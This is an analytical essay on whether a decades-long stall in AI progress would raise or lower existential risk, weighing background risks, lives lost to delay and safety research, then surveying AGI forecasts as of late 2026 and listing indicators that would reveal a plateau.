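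A longer wait also leaves more time for a war between great powers. Even if humanity easily survived the war, the countries involved might no longer be willing to cooperate on AI, and each might rush to build it first.

### Risks that build up and risks that come with a change

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows the longer people remain vulnerable to something. For example, a large asteroid could hit Earth in any year, so waiting 40 years is about twice as dangerous as waiting 20. A step risk comes with a particular change, such as the launch of the first superintelligence. Waiting doesn't add to a step risk, and people can reduce it if they use the time to prepare.

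The two are connected because a superintelligence that did what people wanted might remove many state risks, for instance by deflecting asteroids or helping to prevent wars. A later launch means people live with those risks for longer.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the risk from other dangers with the benefit of more safety research, using figures from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and natural disasters and pandemics have an even lower chance. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year, around 1/300 of the paper's estimate of how much a year of safety research reduces risk. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years for superintelligence with little added risk.

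Ord rates other new technologies as more dangerous. He put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. Together these come to about 8%, or 0.09% a year if spread evenly. Some of these are step risks, because they would come with the arrival of a particular technology, but nobody knows when those technologies will arrive, so a yearly chance is a reasonable approximation.

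All of these figures are one person's judgements. *Superintelligence 27*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes a reader's objection that Bostrom underestimated state risks. The objection relies on the "Great Filter", the idea that something prevents nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If that obstacle is still ahead of us, civilisations at our stage may be in more danger than they appear. The argument is very speculative, since the obstacle could just as well be behind us.

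Binder (2021) worked out a rule for when to stop waiting, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Let p be the chance that a launch goes well, p′ the amount by which p rises each year, and λ the yearly background risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe from other sources. Waiting increases the overall chance of survival as long as:

p′/p > λ

If AI risk falls by a fixed proportion k each year, this means waiting until the risk has dropped to λ/(k + λ). If k is 10% and λ is 0.1%, people should launch when the risk reaches about 1%.

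A government that cared mainly about its own survival would launch sooner. If it put its chance of destruction at 1% a year, then under the same formula it would launch at a risk of about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then make things worse, because the government would launch immediately instead of waiting for the risk to fall further. Safety research during a stall could therefore achieve less than it seems to, if rivals responded to each improvement by launching earlier.

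### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the risk from AI would be 20% without a lull, and that preparation during a 20-year lull would remove 8 percentage points but a faster restart afterward would add 5. The risk would then be 17%.

People also have to survive the lull. If the delay adds background risk of b a year, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − b)²⁰ × (1 − 0.17)

With b at 0.1%, people have about a 98% chance of reaching the end of the lull, and the total risk is about 19%, slightly lower than without a lull. With b at 0.5%, the total risk is about 25%, clearly higher than without a lull. The risk is the same with or without a lull when b is about 0.18%.

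The table shows how the result changes with other invented numbers.

| Points removed by preparation | Points added by faster restart | AI risk after the lull | Total risk if b is 0.1% | Total risk if b is 0.5% | Value of b at which the lull makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 17% | 19% | 25% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 0 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 0.48% |
| 12 | 5 | 13% | 15% | 21% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 5 | 21% | 23% | 29% | None, since the lull is always worse |

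The value of b should include only the risk that the extra years add. Advanced AI wouldn't remove every other danger, so some background risk would remain even without a lull. If the risk from other sources were 0.3% a year without advanced AI and 0.2% a year with it, each year of delay would add only 0.1 percentage points. Counting the full 0.3% would overstate the added risk threefold.

Ord's figures for dangers other than AI come to about 0.09% a year, so each year of delay could add at most that much risk. In the first row of the table, this would give a total of about 18%. The lull would be slightly safer, but the two-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the invented numbers.

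A boom in biotechnology could reverse the result. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at about 0.03% a year. With his other estimates unchanged, that risk would have to nearly quadruple before the lull in the first row became more dangerous than no lull. But governments could also use the time to build better defences against pandemics, which would lower b.

A longer lull isn't necessarily better. If 40 years of preparation removed no more risk than 20 years, b would have to stay below about 0.09% a year for the lull to reduce the total risk. The same would be true if researchers solved the easier problems early and then had nothing new to study.

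### What people would lose by waiting

The worked example leaves out people who die of ordinary causes during the lull. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence might cure most diseases and even reverse ageing. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

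His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it goes well and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then increases average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

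The choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. Let p₀ be the risk at the start, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative wait, launching immediately is best. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years. A 20-year wait is never best unless the starting risk is at least 80%.

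Bostrom's formula overstates the harm of waiting because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. The actual death rate is about 0.8%, since most deaths happen in old age. Under the formula, 39% of people alive today would die during a 20-year stall, compared with about 15% at today's death rate.

Even if a 20-year stall removed the risk from AI completely, it would increase the life expectancy of people alive today only if the risk had been above roughly 14%. The lull in the worked example reduces AI risk by just three percentage points, so it would lower their life expectancy. This result depends heavily on superintelligence making very long lives possible and on most people being able to get the treatments soon after launch.

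Other considerations would make waiting more attractive. Many people care less about years in the distant future, or would refuse to risk the life they have for a much longer one. Bostrom finds that the best delays get longer when he includes such preferences, although caring less about the future can shorten them if life after superintelligence is much better. Ordinary medicine could also reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. Bostrom estimates that if it soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year delay would cause fewer deaths than a 10-year delay would now. Doctors are more likely to achieve something like that during a stall of several decades than during a short one.

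A delay would also be worse for old and seriously ill people than for healthy young people, who can more easily wait.

A stall would also delay smaller benefits. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) uses the 1.2 million road deaths each year as an example of what faster AI progress might help prevent. But companies could keep improving how they use existing AI during a stall, so it wouldn't necessarily delay self-driving cars by 20 years.

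Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he counted future generations. He argued that every delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible future lives, but that lowering existential risk matters far more. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing the chance of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth as much as ten million years of it, far more than a 20-year delay would lose. The three-point reduction in the worked example would easily justify the lull, provided that background risk didn't cancel it out.

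### Replies from people who put safety first

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects to leaving future generations out of the calculation. He cares about them himself, and Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many others to care. He also doubts that people want to maximise their expected years of life. He thinks if you offered the average person a chance to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe, they would think you were mad.

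Haggstrom gives no survey evidence that most people would reject such an offer, but the claim is plausible. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He models this caution and finds that it changes the waiting times only moderately, although his adjustment may be too small to capture how people feel about everyone dying together.

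Haggstrom's other objection is that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. This is a stronger reply than disputing the waiting times, because a developer could calculate them correctly and still have no right to gamble with everyone else's lives. Nobody would have voted for a stall either, but people would still be free to decide later whether to build superintelligence.

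Bostrom's position is less extreme than readers might infer from the 97% figure. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that for future work that might never happen. When a critic in the discussion of the paper worried that people would quote it as a vague argument for going faster, Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse counting only existing people. He regards their interests as one part of a more complicated moral view.

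Much of this disagreement is therefore about whose lives to count. Someone who gives great weight to future generations should welcome a stall that lowers total risk even slightly, but someone who counts only people alive today should want a much larger reduction to justify a 20-year wait.

### A stall compared with a deliberate pause

A deliberate 20-year pause would need an international agreement. A developer that stopped alone would soon lose its lead, and a ban in one country could move the work abroad or into military programmes.

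Bostrom lists several ways such an agreement could go wrong. Some countries might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict. Strict enforcement could also give governments dangerous surveillance powers, and a temporary ban could become permanent. An unplanned stall has none of these problems. It requires no inspectors, and it holds back careless developers as much as careful ones.

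The drawback is that nobody controls when a stall begins or ends. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after a few more years. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

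A stall comes before AGI, when researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will look like. A one-year pause at the right moment could therefore produce as much safety progress as many years of stalling. But Bostrom assumed these rates of progress, and his plan relies on developers stopping when they have a very valuable product ready to sell.

Safety research would probably do better in a pause than in a stall, even if both came before AGI. Governments that had agreed to stop for the sake of safety would have a reason to fund the research, and work on language models would be more likely to remain useful. If researchers could remove 12 percentage points of AI risk instead of 8, total risk in the worked example would fall from about 19% to 15%, with background risk at 0.1% a year.

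Governments could plan how to end a pause, for example by requiring developers to pass certain tests or by letting them increase the size of their training runs gradually. Such a plan could collapse if one country broke the agreement. But a stall could end with a breakthrough at a small private laboratory, and governments might not learn of it until the new system was already in use.

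## How likely a decades-long stall is and what would reveal one

A decades-long stall looks unlikely. Few people have forecast one directly, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and someone can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting a stall. In December 2026, there were signs of trouble in AI finance but not in AI capabilities.

### The argument that AGI comes soon or much later

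80,000 Hours argues that the yearly chance of reaching AGI should start to fall around 2028–2032, unless AI is good enough at research by then to make up for slower growth in compute and the research workforce. It reasons that discoveries are most likely while the resources behind them are growing fastest. The total compute available for training and running AI is now growing about threefold a year, and the research workforce is growing quickly too. Neither can grow this fast much beyond 2030, because chips, power, money and skilled people would run short.

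Progress would slow gradually. 80,000 Hours thinks progress that now takes two years would take three to five if only compute growth slowed, and five to seven if workforce growth slowed sharply too.

80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI has transformative effects within the next few years and a 30% chance that this happens later but before 2036. The remaining 30% includes a scenario in which AI automates well-defined tasks but the world otherwise looks normal for decades. These estimates assume no major pause, and 80,000 Hours warns that they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

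The split implies that the yearly chance drops less after 2029 than "2030 or much later" might suggest. If the first 40% covers the years to the end of 2029, the yearly chance is about 16% until then and still about 11% from 2030 to 2035. It stays that high because developers who were close in 2029 would probably get there in the early 2030s even at a slower pace.

Some people who accept that progress will slow still think AGI is likely by 2040, because ten more years of better chips and algorithms would be enough to reach it. The strength of this argument depends on how fast algorithms improve. With flat spending, ten years would yield about five years' worth of progress at the recent pace if algorithms kept improving as before, but less than two if their improvement slowed in proportion to compute growth.

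The researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman expect growth in compute to slow, but they don't expect a stall. In their 2025 discussion for Epoch AI, they still projected economic growth of 10% a year by 2035, and one of them said the forecast "goes bananas" by 2040.

### A model with two yearly chances

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the years after 2030. Let a be the yearly chance of AGI from 2027 to 2030 and b the yearly chance from 2031 on. The chance that there is still no AGI at the end of 2050 is:

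(1 − a)⁴ × (1 − b)²⁰

If a is 10%, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If b is 3%, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 is 0.54 times that, or about 36%. The table shows the results for other values of a and b, all of them invented.

| Yearly chance, 2027–2030 | Yearly chance from 2031 | No AGI by end of 2030 | No AGI by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 66% | 36% |
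| 10% | 1% | 66% | 54% |
| 10% | 10% | 66% | 8% |
| 5% | 3% | 81% | 44% |
| 20% | 3% | 41% | 22% |

The later chance matters most because it applies for 20 years instead of four. Raising the early chance from 5% to 20% halves the final figure, from 44% to 22%, while raising the later chance from 1% to 10% cuts the final figure from 54% to 8%. The later chance is also harder to estimate, since it depends on how AI research would go with slow-growing inputs, and today's developers have never had to work that way.

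Being unsure about the later chance makes a long wait more likely. Suppose someone thinks 1% and 10% are equally plausible. The probability of a long wait is 54% at the first rate and 8% at the second, so they should use the average, 31%. Averaging the rates first, to 5.5%, would give only 21%.

The model doesn't estimate how fast AI improves before AGI arrives, so a world without AGI in 2050 might have had either a stall or steady progress towards a very distant goal.

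### Current forecasts of AGI

The best recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which questioned a panel in April and May. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

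The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the expert's median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and AGI would become more likely than not around 2057. This calculation is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

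The same panel was much less pessimistic about AI's importance. On average, the experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did, including an 11% chance that its impact will be comparable to the rise of humans.

As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car from instructions. These requirements are easier in some ways than outperforming nearly all professionals, but assembling the car requires robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out.

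AI Impacts ran its last large survey of researchers in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a firm date in mind.

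The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In the next update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model gave him 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. Although Halstead expects automated coding soon, he leaves a 20% chance that it takes more than eight years.

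Some of these forecasts also exclude possible causes of a stall. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and AI Impacts told respondents to assume that no major disruption interrupts science. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would violate both assumptions. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25% in February 2025, and thinks one would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. But it also thinks new American factories could resume supply within a couple of years, so even an invasion would more likely cause a temporary slowdown than a decades-long stall.

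The shortest forecasts come from people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Both have a stake in a future with powerful AI, and Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously.

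The optimists have a good recent record, though. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts somewhat less, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd also wrote the 80,000 Hours article, whose numbers were too low, so he was partly assessing his own work. These 18 months are a good reason to move forecasts for the next few years earlier, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because compute was growing quickly throughout.

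80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and that none is especially reliable. In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The newer panel's answers imply more than 40%, although the definitions differ.

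### Why a late date is not a forecast of a stall

A forecaster's date for AGI doesn't show how likely they think a stall is. One forecaster may expect AGI in 2050 because they think it is a long way off and AI will improve steadily until then. Another may have a median of 2030 but expect a stall if AGI hasn't arrived by that year, and so give a stall more weight despite the earlier date. Forecasting a stall requires a prediction of how fast AI will improve, and most surveys of AGI dates don't ask for one.

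The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the speed of progress on one measure, METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Taken literally, these forecasts mean the horizon would double only every two and a half to three years, compared with about every four months recently, which would be a severe slowdown. But the experts forecast the two dates separately, and many probably never worked out the growth rate. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

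In another part of the panel's work, respondents were asked to divide their probability among scenarios for the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario describes AGI or something close to it, which would leave people who expected a plateau with no good answer to choose.

Doubts about current methods aren't forecasts of a stall either. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of these, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must hold both views. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. The survey is small, and its definition of AGI is fairly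 loose.

### Direct forecasts of a wall or a winter

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio has addressed how likely a stall is more directly than most. In the Guardian's *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), he called it a "clear possibility" that AI will run into an unforeseen difficulty that researchers won't solve quickly. He said this could cause a financial crash because many investors expect progress to continue at its current pace. But Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* also quotes him calling a stall "a minority scenario" and "an unlikely scenario".

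Bengio didn't give a number or a length of time. A difficulty that took five years to solve would fit his description and could ruin many investors, but it wouldn't be a decades-long stall. He has spent years warning about the dangers of advanced AI, so if he has a bias, it is probably towards taking rapid progress seriously.

In 2023, Grunewald estimated a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030. That looks too low after the 2026 sell-off, but he defined an AI winter in terms of investment, so he wasn't estimating the chance of a plateau.

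80,000 Hours leaves a 30% chance that transformative AI won't arrive before 2036, which is a more useful starting point. Some of that 30% must cover slow but steady progress. If a third to a half of it were a real stall, the chance of a stall would be 10–15%. This is a guess based on another guess, but it fits Bengio's description. The full scenario, in which money and researchers also move to a rival technology, must be even less likely.

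### How official scenarios treat slow progress

Governments have included slow progress in their planning without saying how likely it is. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one named "AI disappoints". In that scenario AI has improved somewhat, but many businesses have struggled to use it well and most people are indifferent to it. Investors are disappointed and have started looking to other technologies for the next big development.

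The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has also developed scenarios for AI to 2030, ranging from progress stalling to progress accelerating. It treats all of them as plausible. Including a stall doesn't mean the OECD expects one, since the purpose of such scenarios is to find policies that work in very different futures.

Both exercises end in 2030. They can help a government prepare for a few disappointing years, but they don't cover what happens if safety institutes, laws and grant programmes have to last through 20 such years. Think tanks haven't covered this either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* treats scenarios in which AI causes no disruption as unlikely.

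Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) goes as far as 2035 and describes the slowest progress he could make a good case for, leaving out catastrophes and deliberate pauses. In this scenario, reasoning models would keep getting better at tidy problems but struggle with messy ones, and AI would speed up AI research only about twofold. Investment might fall for a time without a full AI winter. By 2035, AI would be as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it would not have changed the world drastically.

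Part of this scenario has already proved wrong. Newman imagined that people would still be waiting for useful agents well past 2030, but by early 2026 many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful. Other parts still look plausible. AI systems have yet to learn continually from experience, one of the breakthroughs he thought AGI would need.

### Signs to watch

Each link in the stall scenario should leave evidence that outsiders can see. The thresholds in this table are rough judgements because no agreed ones exist, but they are strict enough that a weak product launch or a bad quarter wouldn't meet them.

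| Link | Sign and threshold | Time needed to judge | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from scaling shrink | The best ECI score rises by less than 5 points a year | 3 years | Not met; recently at least 10 points a year |
| Inputs stop growing | Compute for the largest training run grows less than 1.5x a year | 3 years, plus time to estimate it | Not met, though growth had probably slowed |
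| Returns disappoint | The leading developers' combined revenue stops growing | 2 years | Not met; OpenAI's was flat for two months |
| Money leaves AI | Hyperscalers' yearly capital expenditure falls by 30% and stays down | 3 years | Not met; plans for 2027 were still rising |
| Researchers leave AI | A fifth of experienced staff at leading developers leave the field | 5 years | No sign of it, but little data |
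| A rival takes over | One field outside AI attracts more venture capital than AI | 3 years | Not met; AI received 82.7% of American venture capital |
| The lull lasts | The first sign continues | 10 years | Too early to judge |

None of the thresholds had been met by December 2026. The closest thing to a warning was a 54% fall in venture funding between the first and third quarters. Revenue was harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI revenue grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, after the period those figures cover, but Anthropic may have gained what OpenAI lost.

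The first row matters most, because a stall is defined by what AI systems can do. An ECI rise of less than 5 points a year would be less than about a third of its recent pace. All the financial signs could appear without a stall if a few well-funded developers kept improving their models. A stall could also begin while spending was at a record, since companies build data centres years ahead.

A flat index wouldn't be enough to show that AI had stalled. The tests behind it might have become too easy to show differences between the best models, as several already have. Developers might also be keeping their strongest models private, or have paused training for safety reasons. Anyone checking for a stall would need to look at newer tests and at why releases had slowed.

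As of December, the newest evidence was against a plateau. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, according to Inc. Russia. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. A specialist at MIT finished independent technical checks a week later, and the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof. In 2025, Edelman had said only that she wouldn't be very surprised if AI solved the problem within five years.

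This is weaker evidence about the other signs. Even the cautious sceptics expected AI to do well at mathematics. A better test of their view would be whether AI can run a long, messy project in which nobody knows for months whether the work is any good.

### Why one bad year can't establish a stall

People have declared AI stuck several times, then changed their minds within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said AI agents didn't work and would need about another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Landymore describes how the doubts that followed GPT-5 faded almost as quickly when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025.

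A year without AGI is very weak evidence about the long run. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of AGI is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After one year without AGI, they should put the probability of the lower rate at 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. That rises to 62% after five years without AGI and 72% after ten.

A year in which AI systems barely improved would be more informative, because that hasn't happened recently. It would be good evidence that a lull had started, but the first year of a three-year lull looks the same as the first year of a 20-year stall. Someone who thought beforehand that a short lull was four times as likely as a long stall should still think so after one flat year. The odds would begin to shift only once the lull had outlasted most short ones. AI's two funding winters lasted about six years each, so even five bad years would leave a lot of doubt about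 whether the stall would be a long one.

The cause of a slowdown could show earlier whether it is likely to last. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 ECI points, though that may be too high. If several developers trained models with ten times as much compute and gained only two or three points, that would be much stronger evidence of a plateau than a year in which they couldn't afford to try. The evidence would be stronger still if the known alternatives to language models had also failed at a similar scale. Even then, a new idea could end the plateau the following year.
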